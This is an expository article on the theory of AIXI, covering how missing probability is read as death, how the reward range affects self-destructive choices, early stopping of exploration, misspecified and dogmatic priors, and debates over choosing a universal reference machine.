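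An agent may take many steps to learn that a hope is false. Suppose it believes that each step of sitting still brings a 10% chance of heaven. Each such step without heaven multiplies the odds of this belief, relative to a belief that sitting still has no such effect, by 0.9. After 22 steps, the odds have fallen to about a tenth of their initial value. A prior could also put heaven at a fixed date far in the future, and the agent could not refute this until the date had passed. However, discounting reduces the value of a distant heaven. With γ = 0.9, a heaven that starts after 22 steps of reward 0 adds less than 0.1 to the value of waiting.

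In all these cases, the agent survives its mistake and can learn from it. It can't learn from an action that kills it.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's class has to include environments that leave some probability unassigned, because no algorithm can tell which programs produce percepts forever and which stop. For example, after some action an environment might give reward 1 with probability 0.6 and reward 0 with probability 0.3, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

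*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at that step. A policy maps a history ending in a percept to an action, so the agent can't act again if no percept arrives.

The paper then shows that this kind of death is equivalent to a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives reward 0. For any environment with missing probability, it constructs a second environment with one additional percept, which stands for death and carries reward 0. This percept receives the missing probability and repeats forever once it has occurred. The second environment only adds zeros to the sum of rewards, so every policy has the same value in both environments, and AIXI values dying the same as hell.

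### How the reward range sets the agent's attitude to death

Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it changes the value of every option by the same amount. It does change them when the agent's probabilities sum to less than 1 and the missing probability is treated as the chance of death, because the constant changes the rewards of a living agent but leaves the value of death at 0.

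*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves two theorems about this. Both concern an agent that already knows its true environment, and both concern actions that lead to immediate and certain death:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids such an action, provided that some other action has a value above 0.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

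Suppose a robot earns at most 0.9 per step, by cleaning, and a designer subtracts 1 from every reward. It now loses at least 0.1 per step for as long as it runs. Destroying itself is worth 0, so the robot destroys itself.

The theorems don't cover actions that carry only a risk of death, but an example from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows how the same effect arises there. Action 1 gives reward 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives reward 2, but each time the agent takes it, the percepts stop with probability 1/2 and the agent doesn't receive the reward. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t only if it has survived t risks, which has probability 1/2ᵗ, so its value is

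2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The agent prefers the safe action. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, they become −2 and −1. Always taking the safe action 1 is then worth −2, and always taking the risky action 2 is worth −1/3, partly because the agent soon dies and stops losing reward, so it now prefers the risky action. If the designer instead adds 10 to the original rewards, the values are 11 and 4, and the agent would give up far more reward per step to stay alive.

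*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* tentatively suggests that a designer could choose negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent destroys itself once it is able to. The paper concedes that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

### What AIXI learns about its own death

Each time AIXI survives a risk of death, it shifts its belief towards an environment that is identical to the true one but without that risk. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that if the true environment is computable, the probability AIXI assigns to dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero, even if the true probability does not.

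This result covers only the actions AIXI takes. The paper gives the example of an environment in which one action is perfectly safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, it sees exactly what it would see in an otherwise identical environment where jumping is safe, so it keeps its original doubt about the cliff. It becomes confident that it will go on living, but not that it would survive a jump.

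In the cliff example, the untested fear is correct. AIXI's false confidence about the risks it takes routinely is more dangerous.

### Other ways to value the missing probability

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program may fail to make a prediction, and the resulting gap then reflects a defect in the agent's model rather than a feature of the world. They propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that the agent knows something will happen but has no idea what.

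On this reading, the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and each fills the gaps in a different way. The agent can rank policies by their lowest value under any distribution in the set. Wyeth and Hutter express this calculation with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works even when probabilities don't add up to 1.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst way to fill a gap is with reward 0 forever. Death is also worth 0, so the two readings give the same values, and AIXI with its usual rewards behaves identically under both.

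They differ in the example with rewards 1 and 2, where 0 is not a possible reward, so the worst continuation gives reward 1 forever. An agent that always takes action 2 gets at least 1 per step, plus an extra 1 at each step before the percepts stop. The extra rewards are worth 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, for a total of 4/3.

Solomonoff instead suggested rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The agent then ignores the possibility that the percepts stop and expects a reward of 2 at every step.

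| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with nothing afterwards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling to a total of 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent has the same beliefs about the percepts in all three rows, but it prefers the safe action only if it treats the missing probability as death. If the percepts do stop permanently, the other two treatments make it reckless.

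The worst-case treatment removes the dependence on the reward range. Subtracting 3 from every reward also subtracts 3 from the worst continuation, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent with negative rewards also no longer gains by ending its own history. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they see no standard way to redistribute the missing probability.

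Their general version of AIXI leaves this choice to the designer, who assigns a utility to every possible history, including those that end. The main condition is continuity, meaning events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. Without it, a best policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a button that gives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. The agent should press it eventually, but it would always do better by waiting one more step.

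A designer could choose a utility function that is continuous but still reckless, for example by valuing every history that stops as if reward 1 followed forever. The agent could never expect more than that by continuing, so an action certain to end the history at once would always be among its best options, even under AIXI's ordinary prior.

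## Priors nobody rigged: early stopping and priors that leave out the truth

Leike and Hutter deliberately built bad priors by putting heavy weight on a chosen environment or redesigning the reference machine. But AIXI can also settle for too little reward under a prior that nobody designed to harm it. It may try an option a few times, get no reward and stop, and so never find out that the option has started to give reward.

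### Orseau's result

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent that has to learn its environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its value approaches the best value attainable from its current situation. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. An agent trapped in hell still counts as optimal under both standards, because no policy could do better from there.

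In 2004 Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard for all computable environments, including those with randomness. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted this by proving that no Bayesian agent with a static prior meets the weak standard for that class. The designer fixes a static prior in advance, and it changes only through Bayes' rule, so changing the reference machine doesn't help. Lattimore and Hutter describe the proof's key idea as showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

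A short proof for a much smaller class shows how this happens. In every environment in this class, lever β always gives a reward of 1/2, and the agent knows this. The reward from lever α varies between environments, and in the true environment, μ, it is always 0. Any prior that gives μ some weight will do, and γ is 0.9.

1. Each pull of α forgoes a reward of 1/2, which costs the agent 0.05 of its value. Whenever the agent pulls α, the true value of its policy is therefore at most 0.45.
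2. By on-policy convergence, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value. If it pulled α infinitely often, this estimate would be below 0.46 at all but finitely many of those pulls.
3. The agent knows that pulling β forever is worth 0.5, and a Bayes-optimal agent never follows a plan that it rates below an alternative. So it pulls α only finitely often.

Let ν be an environment identical to μ except that α gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent's last pull of α in μ. The agent's experience in ν is the same as in μ, so it keeps pulling β. It receives 1/2 at every step from then on when it could receive 1, and because this gap never shrinks, the agent fails even the weak standard.

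This proof uses geometric discounting, under which every pull of α costs the same share of value. Lattimore and Hutter also prove three limits on deterministic agents, which never choose an action at random:

- No computable agent meets the weak standard, even if all environments are deterministic. For any computable policy π, some computable environment pays 1 whenever the action differs from π's choice and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π gets nothing there. AIXI escapes this construction because it is incomputable.
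- No deterministic agent, computable or not, meets the strong standard for deterministic environments if its discounting scheme is computable.
- If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic agent meets even the weak standard. This scheme gives the agent a growing horizon, which protected it from long punishments in ergodic Markov decision processes but doesn't help it here.

The proof for the strong standard also uses two levers, "up" and "down". Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. With γ = 0.9, three consecutive steps carry about 27% of the remaining weight, so a deterministic agent whose value approaches the optimum must reach a point after which it never plays down three times in a row. Lattimore and Hutter then change the environment from that point on, so that the third consecutive down and every down after it give a reward of 1. Playing down forever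 is now worth 0.81, but the agent never plays down often enough in a row to discover this, and it gets at most 0.5.

Some agents meet the weak standard under geometric discounting, but they deliberately explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, report that an agent called Inq also meets the strong standard under geometric discounting. Inq decides at random when to explore, so the proof that rules out deterministic agents doesn't apply to it. Orseau's theorem therefore shows that AIXI fails to meet a standard that some other agents can meet.

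### A lever that may start to pay

Cohen and colleagues also give an example of early stopping with exact numbers. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 at first and pays 1 from some unknown step i onwards, or else it never pays. The agent gives weight 1/2 to the environment in which action 1 never pays, and weight

1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2))

to the environment in which it starts paying at step i, with steps counted from 0. These weights add up to 1. The environment in which action 1 pays from the very beginning has weight 1/4. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at step 0, and keeping to it if it pays, is worth

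0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Never trying is worth 0.5, so the agent explores.

If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, it can rule out every environment in which the action pays from step 100 or earlier. The later starting dates had a combined weight of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never". After Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that action 1 never pays is 102/103. Even if another try at a later step were sure to succeed in every remaining environment where the action ever pays, it would be worth at most

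(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes action 0 from then on.

The same formula shows that the agent gives up much earlier than step 100. After a failed try at step s, its belief that action 1 will ever give a reward is 1/(s + 3). Another try can be worthwhile only if this belief exceeds 1/11, so the agent never tries again after a failure at step 8 or later. It makes at most nine failed tries. A more patient agent explores for longer but still stops. With γ = 0.99, a failed try loses a smaller share of future reward, and the cut-off moves from step 8 to step 98.

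If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent will have stopped trying it long before then. It gets 1/2 forever, as it correctly forecasts. The true environment still has positive weight, about 1 in 41,000 if the last failed try was at step 100, and this weight never changes because action 0 pays the same in all remaining environments.

The prior gives less weight to later starting dates, as any prior over infinitely many dates eventually must for its weights to have a finite sum. It doesn't single out a policy or make the agent expect hell. A prior that put more weight on later dates would keep the agent exploring for longer, but the agent would lose more reward if action 1 never became rewarding.

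Cohen and colleagues think that stopping exploration "seems like reasonable behavior". Their main theorem implies that an agent which explores enough to be asymptotically optimal is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, unless it can attain near-maximal reward forever. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Orseau's second paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), also calls AIXI's behaviour the most rational, even though it can be suboptimal.

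Whether stopping is a good decision depends on how accurate the prior weights are. An agent that believes action 1 has a 1 in 103 chance of ever yielding a reward is right to stop if the chance really is that low. If action 1 eventually yields a reward in half of all such environments, stopping is a bad decision, even though the agent's reasoning from its prior is just as correct.

### Incomplete learning in economics

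Economists had found the same behaviour decades earlier in sellers choosing among a few known options. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild studied a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. He showed that even a shop that experiments optimally may settle permanently on the less profitable price. A run of refusals at the better price can lower the shop's estimate of demand so far that it stops charging that price, and it then gets no more data that could correct the estimate. Two identical shops with identical customers may therefore end up charging different prices.

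It might seem that the shop gets stuck only because it has just two prices. Andrew McLennan, in *Price Dispersion and Incomplete Learning in the Long Run* (1984), let the seller choose from a continuous range and found that incomplete learning can still occur. An invented example shows why. The seller considers two demand curves, which give the probability that a customer buys at price p:

- Flat curve: 0.8 − 0.03p
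- Steep curve: 1.2 − 0.07p

At a price of 10, half of all customers buy under either curve. A seller who gives the curves even odds and thinks only of the next sale charges exactly 10, because this maximises expected revenue at 5 per customer. The seller can't learn from sales at this price which curve is true, so the odds stay even and the price stays at 10 forever. If the flat curve is true, a price of about 13.3 would earn 5.33 per customer. If the steep one is true, a price of about 8.6 would earn 5.14.

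A seller who also cares about later sales has a reason to try other prices. Raising the price to 11 costs only 0.05 in expected revenue per customer, but the seller learns very little from it, because the curves predict similar purchase probabilities at that price, 0.47 and 0.43. If the seller discounts the future heavily enough, the experiment isn't worth even that small loss.

In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988), David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer showed that under broad conditions the beliefs of an optimal experimenter converge, but not always to the truth. In some problems the best policy leads to complete learning. In others the experimenter, like the always-β agent, settles on an action that is best under its current beliefs and gives it no reason to change them. These results don't depend on incomputable priors or a vast class of environments, so AIXI's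 tendency to stop exploring can't be explained by its generality alone.

### Gridworld experiments from 2017

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran small approximations of AIXI in mazes. Their standard maze was a 10-by-10 grid with one dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent on it. The agent received a penalty of 1 for moving over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It started in a corner and could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so it had to step on a tile to learn whether the dispenser was there. They used a uniform prior, which gives every possibility equal weight, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

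One experiment compared two sets of possible environments. In the first, the agent knew the maze's layout and was uncertain only about which tile held the reward dispenser. In the second, it was also uncertain about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they gave reward. The agent explored more of the maze and earned more reward with the broader set, but with either set it had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150.

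An agent that knows there is only one dispenser has good reason to stay once it finds it. Staying did more harm in one run in a larger maze of 20 by 20 tiles. Using the broader set, the agent explored much of the maze, settled at a mediocre dispenser in the lower part and never discovered a better one near the top.

The choice of prior also mattered. In a maze whose dispenser always gave a reward, the uniform prior gave substantial weight to distant tiles, and the agent often went deep into the maze before it had checked the nearby ones. Another agent used a list of possibilities that began near the starting corner and always acted on the first one it had not yet ruled out. It did significantly better.

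These experiments can't separate the effect of Bayesian reasoning from that of crude planning. The agents looked only six steps ahead and estimated the value of each plan from 600 random simulations, whereas AIXI considers every possible future. Aslanides and colleagues blame the short planning horizon for one odd result, in which the agent did worse with a dispenser that always gave a reward than with one that gave a reward 75% of the time.

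### Too little weight, no test, and no weight at all

An agent that keeps pulling a poor lever may have one of three different faults.

An agent's prior may give the true environment too little weight. In the earlier two-lever example, an agent that gives the generous environment a weight of 0.03 never pulls α. If the generous environment is common, the problem is the prior, and a designer could fix the agent by raising that weight.

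An agent may also never run the test even though its weights are accurate. Suppose that 3 in 100 environments are generous and the other 97 are stingy. The agent behaves as before, but no other policy would earn more on average across these 100 environments. The three agents in generous environments lose out, while the rest avoid a losing experiment. Similarly, if starting dates in the example from Cohen and colleagues occurred with the stated probabilities, an agent whose last failed try was at step 8 would have had a 1 in 20 chance at the outset of facing an action that starts giving reward only later. A designer who wanted these agents to discover the better action would have to make the others explore at a loss.

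Finally, the prior may give the true environment zero weight. Only this case is misspecification in the strict sense, and no amount of evidence can correct it. The table compares the guarantees.

| Guarantee | Too little weight on the truth | Accurate weights but no test | No weight on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value under the agent's own mixture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasts for its own policy become correct | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
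| Highest average reward over environments as they really occur | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Value approaches the best attainable | Only if the class has a self-optimizing policy and the horizon grows | Only if the class has a self-optimizing policy and the horizon grows | Not guaranteed |

Forecasts in the last column are not guaranteed to be correct, because on-policy convergence requires the prior to give the true environment positive weight. The mixture may still predict well if some environment in the class is close enough to the true one.

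### When patience makes a false model worse

In *Active Learning with a Misspecified Prior* (2017), Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack studied an agent whose prior gives the truth no weight. The agent considers only two possible states of the world, and each payoff is the true average for the chosen action plus random noise. They found that in some problems, the beliefs of an agent that cares only about the next payoff can converge, while a sufficiently patient agent's beliefs never do.

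An invented example shows how this can happen. The agent believes that one of two states, H and L, is true, but both are false. The table gives the average payoff of each action.

| Action | If H were true | If L were true | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When the agent takes A, the payoffs average 1.5. This is closer to L's prediction of 1 than to H's prediction of 3, so the agent shifts its belief towards L, where B is the best action. When it takes B, the payoffs average 2.5, which is closer to H's prediction, so the agent shifts back towards H, where A is the best action.

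An impatient agent escapes this cycle. When its belief in H is between 0.6 and 0.9, C has the highest expected payoff for the next step. The predicted result of C is the same in both states, so the agent's belief stops changing and it keeps taking C, which is in fact the best action. A very patient agent never takes C, because it expects to find the true state and earn 3 or 4 per step from then on. It alternates between A and B forever and averages at most 2.5 per step.

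With accurate weights, a more patient agent explores more and is less likely to miss a better option. Here the patient agent keeps running experiments that can't succeed, because the answer is not among the possibilities it considers. More exploration therefore doesn't always fix the problems caused by a prior that leaves out the truth.

### An agent that falls outside its own class

AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is incomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an environment containing another agent like AIXI therefore lies outside this class. In that case, AIXI's prior leaves out the true environment.

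Suppose two AIXI agents each choose a lever at every step, and both receive reward 1 if they choose the same one. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so to predict the next reward, an environment program would have to compute the other agent's choice. No program can do this, or even approximate the choice's probabilities from below, which is the minimum that AIXI's class requires. So each agent's prior gives zero weight to its true environment. Simple programs might still predict the other agent well, but no theorem guarantees that either agent's forecasts will become correct.

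An agent that considers itself part of the world faces a similar problem even when it is alone. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses the same programs to explain its own actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI considers only explanations that a program can compute or approximate from below. Its actions come from a harder calculation than any of these, so the true explanation of the full history may not be among them, even if the environment is very simple.

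Wyeth and Hutter then ask what joint AIXI could learn if an adversary picked the actions. Their environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward equals the action. A person would notice this within a few steps, but for some incomputable sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct next reward never becomes permanently high.

The probability that the mixture doesn't assign to the correct reward is missing probability of the kind discussed earlier. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the forecasts converge to the correct reward, whichever actions the adversary picks. The mixture therefore keeps leaving some probability for the history to end, rather than assigning it to a wrong reward. Rescaling works for every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, but whether it works for random ones is an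 open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a damaging sequence of actions itself.

A more thorough remedy is to enlarge the class until the agent fits inside it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. With access to the oracle, a version of AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so two such agents can each give positive weight to an environment that contains the other. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. They prove that the true world is then among the possibilities these agents consider, so the agents' forecasts for what they actually do become correct. Such an agent still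 needs unlimited computing power, and correct forecasts about its own behaviour don't prevent it from giving up too early on an action that would later have brought reward.

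## Whether some universal prior is the right one

A prior is clearly flawed if it gives the true environment no weight. The dogmatic prior avoids this flaw by giving every computable environment some weight, so anyone who calls it bad needs a different standard.

Predictive success is one candidate. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a 2015 discussion of Leike and Hutter's result on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a prior is as good as the probability it assigns to the world we actually live in. But the dogmatic prior does well by this standard on everything the agent sees. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture ξ give every history h the same probability, so

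ξ′(h) = ½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h) = ((1 + ε)/2) ξ(h)

The dogmatic mixture gives the agent's experience more than half the probability that the ordinary mixture does, however long the agent lives. This is like adding less than one bit to a program's length. Comparing forecasts can therefore hardly distinguish a prior that lets a robot clean from one that makes it sit still. The same participant also admitted that comparing priors by their fit to the data requires a prior over those priors.

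### Müller's search for a natural machine

A natural reply to Leike and Hutter's constructions is that nobody would choose such strange reference machines. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) tried to formalize this intuition. Its example starts with an ordinary machine and a string s, the record of a million coin flips. The ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it produces s from random input with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine outputs s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, it passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The second machine is just as universal, but it produces s with probability greater than 1/2.

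Müller observed that the two machines differ in how easily each can imitate the other. The strange machine needs one extra bit to behave like the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to behave like the strange one. He proposed that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate, and he measured this with a random walk over all universal machines:

1. Start with any universal machine and fix the first bit of its input. What remains is a machine that reads the rest of the input, and it may differ from the first.
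2. If only one value of the bit leaves a universal machine, move to that machine. If both values do, choose between them by a coin flip.
3. Repeat.

The walk always moves from the strange machine to the ordinary one at the next step, because the bit 0 leaves a machine that can only output s. Returning requires about a million coin flips to come out exactly right. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, these shares would form a stationary distribution. Müller could then have used them as weights to average over all machines, without having to choose one.

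Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless series of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. If, for example, the walk leaves the series with probability 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it has about a 58% chance of never leaving. Because the walk can follow such a series forever, it returns to any given machine only finitely many times, and its long-run share of time at every machine is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

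A second argument applies beyond the random walk. Any machine's outputs can be renamed by a computable rule, such as swapping two strings. The renamed machine imitates other machines renamed by the same rule exactly as easily as the original machine imitates their unrenamed versions, so it must have the same weight as the original. There are infinitely many such renamings, and infinitely many equal weights above zero can't add up to 1.

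Müller found smaller sets of machines that do have a stationary distribution. But renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set produces another set that is just as good, so the choice of set is as arbitrary as the choice of machine. He argues that any other method would face the same ambiguity, because nothing in the mathematics determines which string should stand for which object. He has not proved this, since his theorem covers only his own method.

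A weaker requirement is that the prior treat good and bad outcomes alike. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Shane Legg and Joel Veness for a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random has an expected reward of 1/2. One way to construct such a prior is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r.

A symmetric prior can still be dogmatic. Suppose, for example, that rewards are 0 or 1 and that an environment behaves like a symmetric mixture as long as the agent follows π from the second step onwards. Any later departure from π leads to hell if the first reward was 1 and to heaven if it was 0. Inverting all the rewards leaves this environment unchanged, so a symmetric prior can put almost all its weight on it. An agent whose first reward is 1 then follows π to avoid hell.

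### Short translation programs

A simpler test, which goes back to Hutter, is to accept a machine only if the ordinary machine can run its programs with a short translator. One can also require a short translator for running the ordinary machine's programs on the new machine. Both requirements limit how far a designer can favour complicated and unusual environments. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds for their own two machines. In the table, U is the ordinary machine and K is the length in bits of the shortest description on U. The entries in the middle column hold up to a constant.

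| Machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic prior, policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The middle column is small for both machines if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. A translator needs a description of the ordinary machine and a few lines about the change. Specifying m adds only about 20 bits for a lifetime of a million steps.

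The two machines differ in the right-hand column. With a lifetime of a million steps, the bound for the indifference machine is a million bits, because each program must start with a scrambling string of that length. For the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01, the bound is 7 bits. One random program in 128 starts with the 7 bits that switch the machine to ordinary operation, and all the others can run the punishing environment. Departing from π is then worth at most 1/128, which is less than 0.01. Even with ε at one in a billion, 30 bits are enough. A limit of 100 bits would therefore allow an extremely dogmatic machine, provided that the limit for the other translator leaves room for a description of U and π.

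A stricter limit would not solve the problem either. Suppose a designer knows the true environment, which is deterministic and has a 20-bit program. The designer builds a machine on which programs starting with 0 run the punishing twin of this environment, and programs starting with 1 run as ordinary programs. The translator for ordinary programs is one bit long, and the agent at first gives the twin a probability of only 1/2. But if the agent follows π for a while, the odds in favour of the twin can rise to about a million to one, because the twin predicts every percept with certainty while the ordinary mixture spreads its probability over many environments.

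A more basic difficulty is that both translators measure distance from U. If the designer had chosen the dogmatic machine as the standard, it would have passed the test with a translator of length zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the test only moves the choice to the reference machine.

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought that any common programming language, such as C++, would work as long as nobody added anything odd to it. They suspected that the problem arises only in a language designed to cause it, but acknowledged that they had no proof.

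A rough calculation suggests that a prior based on a language such as C++ would not be dogmatic about untested actions. Suppose that the rule "after this action, the reward is 0 forever" adds 20 bits to a program. An environment with this rule then has about a millionth of the weight of the same environment without it. The rule "after this action, the reward is 1 forever" is about equally long, so the two exceptions roughly cancel out. An agent with this prior would have neither a strong fear nor a strong hope about an untested action, at least from these two rules. It would still stop exploring too early in some environments, as Orseau proved for every fixed prior. The calculation also assumes that C++ is closer to the truth about the world than a dogmatic machine is, which is the point in dispute.

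### Scores that anyone can rig

Instead of inspecting the machine, one could judge a prior by how well the resulting agent performs. Legg and Hutter proposed a score for this in 2007. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × (value of π in ν) = value of π in ξ

The score of every policy lies strictly between 0 and 1, because both heaven and hell have some weight. AIXI has the highest score if the test and the agent use the same prior. If they use different priors, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. The proof, here with γ = 0.9 and a target within 0.1 of the lowest score, has three steps:

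1. The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward under ξ. No program can compute this agent's whole policy.
2. A table can store its actions for the first 29 steps, after which less than 5% of the total weight of rewards remains. A program that follows the table and then always takes the same action scores within 0.05 of the minimum.
3. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy this program so closely that their values differ by less than 0.05 in every environment. AIXI therefore scores within 0.1 of the minimum.

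Changing the test can also change an agent's score. As described earlier, one choice of weights gives ordinary AIXI almost the lowest score because its first action leads to hell, and another gives almost the highest score to an agent that does nothing. A participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that whichever language a designer chooses, an adversary who picks the environment can make AIXI fail. This is true, but the adversary can do the same to any agent whose first action is predictable, so this vulnerability is no reason to prefer one prior to another.

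Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior's weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it if the class of environments contains all computable ones.

The argument uses "buddy environments". Suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history, while some reward is still at stake. The buddy environment of π reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and reward 0 forever if it doesn't. It is computable even if π is not, because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. The other policy does worse than π in this environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every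 environment.

A robot that drives into a wall all day is therefore Pareto optimal, because in some computable environment driving into that wall leads to maximum reward forever. The buddy environments need only finitely many states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal for some much smaller classes of environments.

AIXI does not meet other standards of optimality. Only an agent that knows the true environment in advance can follow the optimal policy for it, no policy is self-optimizing for AIXI's class of environments, and AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

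*From AGI to ASI* claims that no agent can outscore AIXI, but this claim is also relative to the prior. The survey, which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, defends the preference for simple environments as a principle with a mathematical basis, but accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It also considers limiting the score to tasks that interest people, now or in the future. This would remove many of AIXI's guarantees, and someone would still have to decide which tasks count.

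### A learning phase instead of a correct prior

A participant in the LessWrong discussion denied that a single correct prior exists and instead proposed a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it take many different actions so that it can learn that departing from π does not lead to hell. The participant expected all universal priors to give the same result after a long enough phase.

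For prediction, there is good support for the view that the choice of universal prior matters less as more data come in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes this convergence of different Solomonoff priors as a standard response to the problem of choosing a machine. An agent under an operator's control is in much the same position as Solomonoff's predictor, because it observes the results of actions it did not choose.

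How long the phase must last depends on the prior. For the original dogmatic prior, one forced departure that brings any reward is enough.

A less certain punishment takes longer to refute. Suppose the agent gives odds of a million to one in favor of the belief that each departure from π carries a 1% risk of hell. Each harmless departure multiplies these odds by 0.99, so reducing them to one to a hundred takes about 1,830 forced departures. Each further factor of ten in the initial odds adds about 230 departures. The participant who proposed the phase accepted that a ridiculous prior would need a ridiculously long phase, and so granted that some universal priors are better than others.

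No fixed phase length works for every universal prior. Suppose the operators plan a phase of a million steps. Let a punishing environment copy ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and after that send the agent to hell for any departure from π. Specifying when the punishment starts adds only about 20 bits to the program. With ε = 0.01, the agent's belief in this environment is 99% both before and after the phase, because nothing that happens during the phase is evidence against it.

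### Actions that nobody dares to take

Another participant asked how the operators would know that the agent had explored enough. The prior might give a large weight to an environment that looks like our universe, except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator would make the agent try this, so the exploration phase would not correct the agent's false belief.

The hatch in the earlier example raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The operators know that the shaft has no exit and will not send the robot down to prove it. They could send a cheap spare robot and show the first one the result. But a prior can favour an environment in which the hatch leads to heaven only for the first robot, and the spare robot's failure is no evidence against that environment. Under an ordinary prior, the robot would learn from the spare one, because an environment with this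 exception takes extra bits to describe and so gets less weight. An agent can therefore learn about a dangerous action from similar cases only if its prior treats them as similar.

The second participant argued that a learning phase of forced exploration would help only an agent with a "semi-good" prior, one that reliably becomes good after a certain amount of such exploration. An agent with a good prior already explores sensibly, and an agent with a bad one may keep a disastrous belief that the phase never tests. The participant knew of no proposal for a semi-good prior.

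This participant suggested instead finding the designers' own prior and building it into the agent. The proposer of the learning phase replied that one can't infer from people's choices alone how much weight they give to each world. If an agent ranks its options by multiplying the weight of each world by the utility of what happens there, then doubling a world's weight and halving all its utilities changes none of the agent's choices. The proposer added that even with a formula for the right prior, an agent with limited computing power could only approximate it at first and would still need to learn.

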